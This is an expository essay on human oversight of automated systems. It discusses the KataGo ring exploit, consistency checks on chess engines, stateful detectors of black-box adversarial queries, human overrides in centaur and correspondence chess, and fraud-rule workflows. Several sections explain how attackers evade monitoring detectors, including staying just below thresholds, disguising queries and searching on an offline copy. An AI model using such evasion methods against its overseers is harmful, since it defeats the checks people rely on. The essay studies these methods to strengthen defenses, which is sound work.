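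The more recent experiments with probe trials are somewhat more encouraging. When researchers scattered known targets through the task and gave feedback after each, people missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often they had practiced on that particular kind of target. By analogy, staged ring attacks would probably make overseers better at catching rings but do little to help them catch the attack without a ring that Tseng and colleagues found later. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Staged cases may avoid that problem if overseers learn immediately afterward that the cases were staged, since the system's real record stays the same.

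### The overseer as a detector

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer of an AI system much like a screener looking at suitcases. They use signal detection theory, which separates two things that a count of misses mixes together: how well the overseer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones (sensitivity) and how readily the overseer calls an output faulty (response bias).

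The distinction matters because an overseer who misses most attacks may be behaving sensibly. Suppose that attacks happen in one game in 1,000, and that an attack raises the overseer's suspicion by two standard deviations on average. An overseer who steps in whenever suspicion is more than one standard deviation above normal catches 84% of attacks, but also steps in during about 160 of every 1,000 ordinary games. To get down to one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary games, the overseer has to wait until suspicion is 3.1 standard deviations above normal, and then catches only 14% of attacks. Telling this overseer to be more vigilant would mostly move them back toward 160 false alarms. They need a tool that makes attacks look more different from ordinary games.

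Choosing a threshold for raising an alarm takes judgment as well as numbers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) repeats an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring system invites 30% of female candidates and 40% of male candidates to an interview. The ratio of the two rates, 75%, may indicate unfairness under the provider's standard, but the overseer or their supervisor often still has to judge whether the system is actually unfair. With ten women and ten men, the gap is a difference of one person. If 40% were the normal rate, detecting a fall to 30% would take about 530 candidates under the delay formula, at one false alarm per 100,000 candidates.

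Time pressure can make exploitation harder to notice. In a worked example about automated interviews, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the risk that poor evaluations may go undetected because there are many applicants and little time for real-time oversight. An overseer in that position cannot examine every decision closely, so an alarm that flagged suspicious ones would help even if it were wrong fairly often.

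### Catching a system in a contradiction

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes an alarm that partly avoids Bainbridge's objection. A person who cannot tell whether a chess program has evaluated a position correctly can still tell when two of its evaluations contradict each other. For example, if a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating it by 90 degrees does not change who is winning. A program that rates the original and rotated boards very differently must be wrong about at least one of them.

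They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any person, on several such rules. Swapping the two sides' pieces should leave the evaluation the same for the player in the corresponding position. The evaluation should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move, and it should barely change after the program's own recommended move, since the program is supposed to assume best play already. They used 400,000 positions from a database to test these three rules, and 200,000 artificial positions without pawns to test rotations and reflections of the board.

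Leela was usually consistent. On its scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), its evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of the tests with rotations and reflections and 0.03% of the tests with recommended moves. Some of these errors were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68%, but the estimate fell to 0% after its recommended move, which allowed White to force checkmate. A novice could see from that drop that something had gone wrong, even without knowing the right move.

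An overseer could run the recommended-move check during a game. If a game has 40 decisions and they resemble the tested positions, an alarm set at 0.5 would sound in roughly one game in 80, and one set at 0.25 in about one game in 13. Most of those alarms would point to real mistakes, though usually not to exploits. That workload seems manageable for someone supervising a few games, and a deeper search would reduce it. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as many positions, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

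Random checks, however, underestimate how many failures an opponent could find. Fluri and colleagues also used a search program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger, and it found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. A test of a narrow AI system that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation gave a similar result. The system seldom changed its answer when the researchers reworded a random fact in a case, but when they reworded the fact it weighted most heavily, it changed its answer in half of the cases where it had originally predicted no violation.

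These checks probably would not have caught the KataGo exploit in time. Turning the board or swapping the colors leaves the ring intact, so KataGo would presumably make the same mistake before and after the change and pass the test. The recommended-move check would raise an alarm when KataGo's win estimate collapsed, which often happened only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues exposed the fault by changing a single stone, but an overseer would be unlikely to think of that check before learning that rings are the problem.

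A contradiction therefore proves that the system made a mistake, but consistency is only weak evidence that it made none. Fluri and colleagues make the same point about their method, and add that the remaining failures in stronger systems may be so rare that only a targeted search can find them. Their search looked for positions that fail the checks. They did not test the checks against an adaptive opponent, who would know about them and look for mistakes that pass.

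### A signal inside the network

Wang and colleagues found a possible warning signal inside KataGo. They measured the activity in each layer of the network on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one without. They made each pair by changing the color of one stone or two adjacent stones, or by moving one stone a single space, without changing the best move or the winner.

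Layer 26 of the network computes 256 separate maps of the board, called channels. When the ring was complete, two or three of these channels changed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out when Wang and colleagues compared the original network with a version that KataGo's developers had trained on ring positions. As a control, the researchers made an equally small change to a position whose ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

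This signal could warn an overseer early because it depends on the ring being complete and can appear before KataGo evaluates its position as losing. In Kellin Pelrine's published win, a warning when the ring closed would have given even a weak player up to 115 moves to examine the ring and count its liberties. The signal was weaker in the one pair where the ring was safe, which might help an overseer ignore harmless rings.

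But this is far from a working alarm. Wang and colleagues examined only a few positions that they had chosen or built by hand. They did not measure how often the channels would react in ordinary games, or test the signal against an opponent who knew about it. They suspect that these channels may show the effects of the fault more clearly than its cause. The channels would presumably not react to an attack that involves no ring, and since retraining changes them, the developers might have to find the signal again in each new version of KataGo.

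A more basic limitation is that the researchers knew where to look because they already had examples of the exploit. This kind of alarm can reveal a known exploit earlier, which gives overseers more time to stop it, but it is unlikely to reveal a new one.

### Noticing the search for an exploit

An opponent usually has to search for a weakness before using it, and sometimes the overseer can see that search. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a detector for such searches. The detector is designed for an image classifier that customers can use only over the internet, by sending a picture and receiving a label. An attacker wants to change a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Without a copy of the classifier, the attacker typically has to send thousands of slightly different versions and learn from the labels.

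The detector keeps a history of each customer's pictures. A second network turns every picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. When a new picture comes in, the detector finds the 50 most similar ones in the history and flags the account if their average distance from the new picture is too small. Chen and colleagues set the limit so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures if these arrived in random order. The person reading the alarm does not need to know whether the classifier labeled the pictures correctly.

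In tests of the detector on small pictures of ten kinds of object, one standard attack needed about 14,700 queries to succeed and triggered 288 detections on the way. Another needed about 325,000 and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one detection for every 51 queries. This is about as fast as the design allows, since the detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and clears its history after each detection. Unlike an alarm based on results, the detector therefore raises an alarm long before the first loss. If the company closes the account after each detection, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one mislabeled picture.

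Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector, assuming an opponent who knew how it worked but had no access to the network that measures similarity. Their most effective method used another network to disguise each query, so that successive pictures looked different to the detector but still got informative answers. It succeeded in 76% of attempts and triggered 97 detections on average, or one for every 138 queries. The disguise made the attack harder to notice, but an attacker would still have needed about 97 accounts. If the company kept each customer's history for 100 hours, an attacker who wanted to avoid any detection would have needed more than a year, even if they knew in advance which queries would trigger one.

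Later attacks were better at avoiding detection. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adjust the size and direction of their changes to stay just outside the detector's limit, and notes that innocent queries can also look suspiciously alike. *Blacklight* (2020), which introduced a faster detector, reports that the original detector flags only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts can continue. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) showed that a fairly simple attack could evade Blacklight as well.

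Lee and colleagues propose looking at how the answers change over time. This helps distinguish an attacker, who chooses each picture based on the last answer, from a security camera, which also sends thousands of nearly identical pictures but doesn't choose them that way. Their detector caught up to 100% of attacks, compared with 42% for an earlier detector, and had a false positive rate of at most 6%. It also remained effective against an attack designed to adapt to such defenses. That false positive rate may still be too high for a busy service, because 10,000 innocent cases could produce up to 600 alarms for somebody to review.

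None of these detectors can detect a search that takes place on another system. Chen and colleagues say this about attackers who practice on a substitute model and send only the finished picture. They add that an attacker who would accept any mistake can try ordinary pictures, since a classifier that is right 92% of the time will make an error after about 13 of them. Wang and colleagues found the KataGo exploit by searching on their own copy of the program, so the owner of a KataGo bot could have kept a perfect record of every visitor and found no trace of the search. These detectors are more promising for a bank or an email provider that keeps its filter private, because outsiders then have more reason to experiment on the real system.

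Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working properly. The question is harder to answer when an opponent is trying to make the system fail. If a detector raises no alarms for a month, there may have been no attacks, or an attacker may have learned to stay below its threshold. Overseers can test the detector with staged attacks, but those will resemble the attacks they already know about.

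## Overruling a stronger system in human-computer chess

An overseer who suspects a mistake still has to decide whether to overrule the system. When the system is nearly always right, overruling it would do harm in most cases. Chess players have faced this choice since the late 1990s, in competitions that let them consult chess programs, known as engines, during their games.

### When an override pays

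Suppose a system gets a share e of its decisions wrong. The overseer corrects a share h of those mistakes and gains G each time, but also spoils a share f of the good decisions and loses L each time. Overriding pays only if

e·h·G > (1 − e)·f·L.

An overseer might correct 90% of the mistakes made by a system that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions. If a correction gains as much as a spoiled decision loses, the overseer does more good than harm only if f, the share of good decisions they spoil, is below 0.0009/0.999, or about one in 1,100. An overseer who spoiled 1% of good decisions would do about 11 times as much harm as good.

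The size of the gains and losses from overruling matters as much as how often they occur. If a correction saves the game and a needless override does only a hundredth as much harm, the limit on f rises to 9%. The amateur in the earlier example disagreed with 60 of KataGo's 150 moves. Overruling all 60 would help on balance only if the one rescue gained more than the other 59 overrides lost in total.

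The limit also shrinks as systems improve. Halving e roughly halves the share of good decisions that the overseer can spoil before doing more harm than good. A person who improved a chess engine's play in 2005 could therefore have weakened a better engine's play ten years later, even if their own skill had not declined.

### Advanced chess and the amateurs of 2005

Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer, introduced a format he called advanced chess, in which each player uses an engine to explore possible moves but makes the final choice. Kasparov hoped this would raise the level of play and remove blunders. León, Spain, hosted such events for leading players between 1998 and 2002. A human and a program playing as one team became known as a centaur.

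Kasparov later remarked in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books) that people were starting to play more like computers. This is bad for a human-computer team, because a person who has learned to judge positions as the engine does will tend to miss what the engine misses.

Freestyle chess relaxed the rules further by allowing any help, including several people and several engines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a large event that June. They were ordinary club players rated 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the field. They ran four engines on three computers and won the final 2½–1½ against a grandmaster, his highly rated colleague and their computers. Some people suspected that Kasparov had secretly helped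 them, but he denied it.

The final lasted only four games, and the losing team also used engines. The amateurs' win is therefore some evidence that skill at running engines can outweigh skill at chess, but weaker evidence that a person improves on an engine left alone. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a later comparison of the same players in both kinds of event found no link between their results as humans and as centaurs.

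### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 came closer to a direct test, because some participants let an engine play by itself. Thirty players met in 29 rounds, with 90 minutes each per game plus 15 seconds a move. *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, by the tournament director and correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel (2014), reports that after 18 rounds centaurs led unattended engines by 53½ to 42½, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses.

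That lead is partly due to the centaurs having the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and about 44% with Black, so an even split of colors would have given them a little over 54%. Luck could also account for much of the lead. If both sides had been equally likely to win each of the 37 decisive games, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 would still have occurred about one time in ten.

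The centaurs won four games, lost four and drew 22 against a private engine that ran on unusually strong hardware. Their whole lead came from games against other engines, and many centaurs had two computers for analysis, so better equipment may explain part of that lead.

Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there. Some of that advantage came from studying the opponent. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, a profile of the runner-up, calls predictability a weakness of chess computers. Alcala had seen an automatic engine lose with a particular opening in round 5, and he prepared for that opening before he played the engine. In that game he did what an exploiter does to a fixed system. A centaur's score therefore reflects skill at attacking the opponent's engine as well as the skill an overseer needs, which is correcting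 one's own.

One game shows how a supervisor can miss an engine's mistake. In round 9, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen move, but several engines rated it as roughly equal. Günes trusted them, traded pieces and drew. The win depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. In later tests, one engine needed 80 minutes to give the queen move even a slight edge. Yet when someone played the next few obvious moves and left the engine Stockfish running, it found the winning line in about half a minute. To find the win, Günes needed to suspect that the queen move deserved a closer look and have an engine analyze it further, but he didn't need to out-calculate the engines.

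People also did damage through slips that involved no judgment. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014), a participant's review of the event, attributes seven errors to mouse slips and wrongly entered moves, including one that allowed immediate checkmate. Three of the seven clearly changed a result. If each player made about 50 moves a game, seven slips in 435 games come to roughly one in 6,000 moves. In the example with e = 0.001, slips alone would account for almost a fifth of the harm an overseer is allowed. Unattended engines don't misclick, though Molina also lists a few games affected by engine bugs.

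### Grading the moves

Scores depend on who played whom, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* grades the moves themselves. It uses Stockfish 4, released in 2013, to analyze the games of the eight big freestyle tournaments held from 2005 to 2008 and those of engines playing alone in the same years. Each group includes about 850 performances of at least 100 moves each.

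Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's first choice. In the ranking by average error size, the teams took slightly less than half of the top places. The engines' best results on that measure came largely from a series of test matches at long time limits.

Freestyle teams of that period seem to have played at least about as well as engines alone. An earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka to evaluate moves, which could have favored the many teams that played with Rybka. Switching to Stockfish removed that problem. But if a player rightly rejected their engine's move for a reason that Stockfish 4 also missed, the analysis would count the better move as an error. The study also doesn't separate the moves on which people overruled their engines from the many on which they agreed.

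### A grandmaster and an old engine

A four-game match in July 2014 shows individual overrides more clearly. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky describes teaming up with a 2008 version of Rybka to play Stockfish 5. Rybka was rated about 3050 and Stockfish 3290, so the standard rating formula gives Rybka alone an expected score of about 0.8 points from four games. With Naroditsky's help, it scored half a point.

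Four games can't show whether he helped or hurt. His notes do show how hard it was to tell good advice from bad.

| Game and move | Rybka's advice | What Naroditsky did | His later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, move 15 | A quiet pawn move | Followed it | The decisive mistake |
| Game 1, move 28 | Open a line for counterplay | Overruled it and closed the position | Rybka was right |
| Game 2, move 16 | One of two pawn captures | Overruled it and chose the other | He was right |
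| Game 2, move 56 | Advance a pawn | Followed it at once, tired | Lost a game he would probably have drawn |
| Game 3, move 15 | Exchange knights | Overruled it and retreated | Rybka was right |
| Game 4, opening | Avoid his favorite defense | Overruled it | Led to the only draw |

In these examples, he was wrong both times he followed Rybka and two of the four times he overruled it. He chose which moments to write about, so they don't show how often he was right overall. But they suggest that his trust in Rybka depended more on his recent experience and energy than on the position. He overruled it on move 28 of the first game after losing faith in it, and in the second he played its suggestion without thinking because he was worn out.

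The game was drawn because neither side could break through. Stockfish moved its pieces back and forth for about 50 moves, still rating its own side as clearly better, until a rule ended the game. Naroditsky recognized the deadlock at once. Although Stockfish played far better overall, it could not judge this kind of position as a person could.

### The shrinking human role

These events partly fit the chronology in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used engines to check for tactical errors. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to engines but added a great deal by choosing among the engines' suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, sometimes just misclicks, increasingly decided games. Eventually, people's main remaining role was preparing openings.

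The 2014 results support the last two stages, since the centaurs' advantage came mainly from the opening and misclicks decided a few games. They don't show that people had become a burden by then, because the centaurs were still slightly ahead. In a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*, Branwen made the stronger claim that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. One reader objected that fully visible games with limited options are a poor guide to other work. Branwen replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had drawn the same kind of lesson from chess when it favored people.

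The objection has some force for an overseer, who may nonetheless be better or worse placed than a chess player to overrule a system. A bank's staff may know things about a customer that a payment filter lacks, whereas a chess engine has the entire position. But an engine's mistake usually becomes clear within the game, and a bank may never learn which of its overrides were wrong.

### Correspondence chess and its draws

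Correspondence chess players have days for each move, and their international federation, the ICCF, lets them use engines. If people can still improve on engines in any form of chess, it should be this one, because being slow is only a small disadvantage.

Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, believes that they can. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he says that the new ideas and long plans in his best games were human, and that computers checked them. His main example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, in which Edwards played a bishop move that appeared to lose a piece. Engines rejected the move even after days of analysis, but when he restarted them a few moves further on, they confirmed that he was winning. Edwards had a reason to persist because he had written a book about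 the kind of sacrifice that made the idea work. As in Günes's game, the engine could verify the right answer once a person had directed it to the right line.

Edwards told Carter (2022), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that when engines disagree with a long-term plan, the human should step in and either reconsider the plan or go ahead with it. He illustrated human planning with his game against Sergey Osipov in the world final, a draw that took thousands of hours and 119 moves. He said that the engines' evaluations were off on most moves.

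The final gives limited support to his case. Edwards scored two wins and 14 draws, tied with three others, and took the title on a tiebreak by a quarter of a point. Only 17 of the 136 games had a winner, and one player lost 13 of those. Among the other 16 players, four of the 120 games had a winner. Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, judged that technical matters decided the title more than pure skill.

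Edwards himself later sounded less hopeful. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he writes that one of his two wins came from a clerical error, and he presents the Lobanov game as belonging to a time before neural-network engines transformed correspondence chess. He thinks the remaining opportunity for humans may be slow maneuvering in positions with locked pawns, as in the Osipov game. There he had a four-step plan to force one enemy pawn down the board. The second step took 37 moves, and the third would have taken more than 50 without a capture or pawn move, but the rules allow a draw after 50 such moves.

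Wins have since become even rarer. In many tournaments, about 98% of games are draws (Nickel, 2025, *Not all draws are the same*). The 34th world final began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws, as Tani (2026) noted with regret in the ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The remaining games may be slightly more likely to produce a win, because a player who sees a chance to win has reason to play on, as Edwards did for 119 moves.

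These draws do not show that the human players add nothing. Every player in the final may use engines, so each game is between two centaurs. If the people on both sides help equally, their contributions cancel out, however large they are. Measuring the contribution would require entering unattended engines in the same event, with the same hardware and thinking time. Some people say they could draw with these players by running Stockfish on a laptop, and Edwards makes a similar point when he challenges them to prove it.

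Draws also hide rescues, because a player who notices the engine drifting into a lost position and saves the game gets the same half point as one who draws by copying the engine throughout. When 98% of games end in draws, a player who won every decisive game would score only 51%. Organizers of engine championships also struggle to tell strong programs apart, and The Spectator reports that one organizer starts games from risky, unbalanced positions to produce more wins. In November 2025 Nickel began testing a different remedy for correspondence players, a scoring system that gives more credit for a draw with extra material.

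But the draws are evidence against a large human contribution. Players surely differ in how well they guide their engines, and if good guidance often decided games, the better guides would win more of them. It is more likely that today's engines, given days per move, seldom make a losing mistake. In the break-even condition, e has become tiny, so people have little to correct and almost no room for error.

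### Knowing whom to trust

Shoresh and Loewenstein isolated the decision to overrule by simulating it. They built a team from two chess programs, Maia and Leela. Maia, which learned from human games, stood in for a strong amateur. Leela learned only by playing itself. When the two programs disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose which move to play. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish with each kind of manager, scoring 1 for a win and ½ for a draw.

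In the first experiment, the two teammates were about equally strong.

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Expert manager, shallow search | 0.478 |
| Expert manager, best result with deeper search | 0.501 |
| Manager trained on game results | 0.544 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 |

The expert manager was another version of Stockfish. With its deepest search, it would have scored 0.942 playing alone, but as a manager it barely beat its own shallow version. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that it chose moves that would have been good if it had continued the game itself, but weaker players had to follow them up. The trained manager had never been taught the rules and did not see the suggested moves. From the results of many games, it had learned only which teammate tended to do better in which positions, but this was more useful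 than chess expertise.

This suggests that an overseer may gain more from studying a system's failures than from getting better at its task. However, the failures were not easy to summarize. Shoresh and Loewenstein also trained a simple weighted formula on features such as the number of pieces under attack, and it chose the same teammate every time.

As Leela's strength increased and Maia's stayed the same, the benefit shrank. With a moderate gap both managers still improved on Leela alone, but with larger gaps neither did. Even then the oracle found large gains, and it seldom chose the weaker player. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker player had a few very valuable moves to offer but the managers could not find them. The oracle is an unrealistic standard, because it simulated how the opponent would reply, which no overseer can do. The experiment also involved no people, so it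 did not test the effects of fatigue or lost trust in a partner.

### When people have the last word

Experiments with real people, mostly outside chess, support the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

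The average covers two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with an earlier study in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. At classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. If people corrected half of the AI's mistakes on the reviews, they gained 13.5 percentage points, so they must have lost 17.5 by spoiling about 24% of its correct answers. By the break-even condition, they would have matched the AI alone if they had spoiled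 about 18%.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever partner did better alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of those results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself.

These experiments may underestimate what a practiced overseer could do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions without practice and never learned which were correct. People received this feedback in only ten of the 74 papers. With feedback, humans and AI together scored 0.12 above the better of the two working alone,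 compared with 0.17 below it without feedback. Both figures are uncertain, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

Still, feedback could plausibly help, since the trained manager in the chess simulation learned entirely from results. Overseers who face an exploit may get far less practice than the manager did, because if attacks are rare, almost none of their feedback will be about decisions an opponent has set up.

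### Rescuing a system from a known exploit

Most of this evidence is about whether a person makes a good system better across a whole game or set of cases. An overseer who knows about an exploit has a narrower job, and the same calculation can come out heavily in their favor.

In the earlier example of 1,000 ordinary games and ten ring attacks, KataGo would make about 150,000 decisions, ten of them fatal. An overseer who weighed every move and caught nine of the ten could spoil only about nine good moves before doing more harm than good, assuming each spoiled move lost as much as a rescue gained. No amateur could be that accurate. But an overseer who stepped in only when a large ring was in danger would be right in about ten of 11 cases, so overruling KataGo in all of them would do more good than harm.

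A needless override would also do little harm there, because KataGo is usually far enough ahead to spare a move when the ring is in danger. Chess has similar positions. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention collections of odd chess problems that people can reason out but that are difficult for superhuman engines, and Naroditsky's deadlocked game was an example from actual play. Such positions are too rare to affect a centaur's tournament score much, so a person could be nearly useless in general play and still be decisive when one arises.

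People assigned to those moments in advance would not have to judge every decision. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work this way. In those, people and AI together did somewhat better than either alone, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. The 2026 update also found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but it did not establish that the division caused them.

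Such an assignment covers only the known trick, so an overseer who followed it would not intervene when KataGo faced an attack that didn't involve a ring.

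## Fraud and spam analysts who rewrite the rules as attackers change

Staff at banks and online platforms constantly face new tricks, so they cannot rely on one memorized pattern, as an overseer watching KataGo for rings could. They also have far too many cases to overrule the system one decision at a time. In early 2011, Facebook's defense against spam and scams checked 25 billion actions a day, according to *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011). The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that a team of 30 people oversaw it, which works out to more than 800 million actions a day per person. At that scale, people can supervise only by changing how the system treats a whole class of cases, often by writing a rule.

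### The path of one payment

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that helps Amazon catch fraudulent orders. In the paper's example, a customer called Smith tries to buy $500 shoes at 3 a.m. on a Monday.

Before a shop accepts such an order, a model estimates the probability of fraud from the price, the time of day, the customer's history and other facts. It has to do this while the customer waits. Facebook kept similar checks under 50 milliseconds so that its site would feel responsive.

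Written rules then turn the score into an action. A simple set of rules might accept every order that scores below 5%, refuse every order above 90%, and send the rest to people for review. Rules can also combine several scores with plain facts. In an example from Stein and colleagues, a rule moves a message to the spam folder if it contains a link and gets high scores from two models, one for fake accounts and one for bad links. Other rules apply before the model runs, such as one that refuses a card its owner has reported stolen.

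*Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* (2026) recommends keeping the risk score separate from the action, because the right action depends on risk and on other factors, such as how busy the analysts are and what the law requires. The separation also lets overseers change what happens to a class of orders without modifying the model.

Doubtful orders go to an analyst, who investigates and then approves or cancels them. An investigation costs money and may annoy an honest customer, so Butler and colleagues calculate when one is worthwhile. The shop should accept an order without investigation if

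s < (c + f + vm) / (v(m + d) + f).

Here s is the estimated probability of fraud, v is the price, m is the profit margin, and d is the share of the price that the shop loses if the order is fraudulent. The cost of an investigation is c, and the cost of bothering an honest customer is f. If m is 10%, d is 90%, c is $5 and f is $10, a $50 order goes to an analyst when s exceeds 33%. For Smith's $500 shoes, the threshold is about 13%. With these values it never falls below 10%, however expensive the order, so a high price alone does not trigger an investigation.

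Analysts also study what got through. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* suggests that they check samples of the orders that the system automatically accepted or refused. This works well for finding common mistakes but poorly for finding a new attack. If one accepted order in 10,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 accepted orders has about a 10% chance of including a fraudulent one.

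### From the first loss to a new rule

Suppose thieves discover that a shop's fraud model gives low risk scores to small gift-card orders from old accounts, and they begin placing such orders from accounts they have taken over. The shop accepts the orders because of their low scores, and no analyst sees them. The shop may not learn of the fraud until weeks later, when a customer reads a card statement and complains. Some customers never notice, and the shop's records then list the fraudulent orders as legitimate.

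Social platforms usually get a sign of an attack sooner, because people who receive spam can report it, delete it or reject the sender's friend request. Stein and colleagues count this feedback as one of the defenders' two main advantages, along with their knowledge of what is normal across the whole site. Attackers also file misleading reports, so Facebook considered each reporter's reputation and limited how many reports one person could make.

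After a few complaints, an analyst looks for what the orders have in common. Analysts at the chat platform Discord do this with Osprey, a rules engine (a program that runs written rules on every event). Miller and Ayu, in *Osprey*, explain that the engine also stores the results in a searchable database, where investigators can chart events and spot, for example, a sudden rise in new accounts.

The analyst then drafts a rule and tests it on past traffic. Suppose the draft catches 60 known frauds among last month's 10 million orders, along with 440 orders that nobody has complained about. Some of the 440 may be frauds that customers have yet to report, so the analyst has to read a sample of them before deciding how good the rule is. The analyst might add a condition, such as a recent change of email address, and the narrower rule would then catch 50 of the frauds and only 70 other orders.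 The shop releases this rule, the thieves find that their orders fail, and they start looking for a variation that works.

Stein and colleagues divide this cycle into four phases. Attack lasts until the defenders notice the attack, and Detect lasts from then until they have a working response. During Defense, the response works but the attacker has not yet realized it. During Mutate, the attacker looks for a way around the response. The attacker benefits mainly during the first two phases, so defenders try to shorten those and lengthen the others. If an attack runs unnoticed for eight hours, continues for another hour while the defenders respond, and then fails for 15 hours until the attacker returns with a new version, the attacker benefits for nine hours out of 24.

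An early phishing campaign on Facebook went through this cycle more than once. Phishing means tricking people into giving away their passwords, usually on a fake login page. The attackers used accounts they had taken over to send hundreds of messages with predictable subject lines, which Facebook could easily filter. They then disguised the text with punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook responded by using signals that were harder to change, including users' spam reports and the internet addresses the messages came from. To get past the address checks, the attackers needed networks of hijacked computers. Facebook eventually stopped that attack, but similar ones kept coming.

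Stein and colleagues conclude that defenders should target whatever is hardest for the attacker to change, even if another feature would identify the current attack more accurately. An analyst who blocks a particular phrase may catch every message until the attacker rewords them.

### Why a rule is faster than a retrained model

A model learns from labeled examples, so to teach it about a new attack, a company has to collect enough confirmed cases, retrain the model, and check that it still catches other attacks as well as before. An analyst can write a rule from a handful of cases by guessing what the attackers are doing. The rule also leaves most of the model's decisions unchanged, so there is less to test.

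Late fraud reports delay both the model and the analyst. If customers take more than two weeks to report half of all frauds, a model trained only on the last two weeks of orders would treat at least half of the frauds in them as honest. The analyst has the same gap in the data when testing a rule, but can act on the first few complaints and adjust the rule as more come in.

Training itself can be quick. Facebook's system could feed new data to some of its models every second, and FraudFox trains in minutes because it only adjusts the weights of a few existing scores. But even these systems have to wait for someone to find out which orders were fraudulent.

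Releasing a rule used to be slow as well. If a rule needed a new signal, Facebook's engineers had to write the signal into the service's code, review and test it, and send it to thousands of machines. They then designed a small language for signals and rules, so that they could load new ones into the running system without a restart. For a later system, Sigma, they replaced that language with Haskell, an established programming language. Engineers can try a rule on real data as they write it, and Sigma checks each action before it takes effect, according to Facebook's *Fighting spam with Haskell*.

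Twitter built a similar system called BotMaker. One part blocks spam as users post it, a second looks for spam shortly afterward, and periodic scans examine longer-term behavior. SecurityWeek's *‘BotMaker’ Helps Twitter Reduce Spam by 40 Percent* quotes a Twitter engineer who said that a code change had previously taken hours or days to write, test and release.

Smaller platforms can now use such tools without building their own. ROOST, an organization that develops open-source safety software, announced in July 2025 that it would make Osprey available to others, and released a first version that October. By the release of version 1.0, Osprey was processing more than 50 million events a day at platforms such as the social network Bluesky, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*. Bluesky grew from about 15 million users in November 2024 to about 39 million in September 2025, and ROOST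 warns that such growth can outpace a safety team's ability to respond.

| System | Stated time to release a rule | Reported volume |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's Immune System (2011) | Not stated, but without a restart | 25 billion checks a day |
| Facebook's Sigma | Minutes | More than 1 million requests a second |
| Twitter's BotMaker | Minutes, down from hours or days | Not stated |
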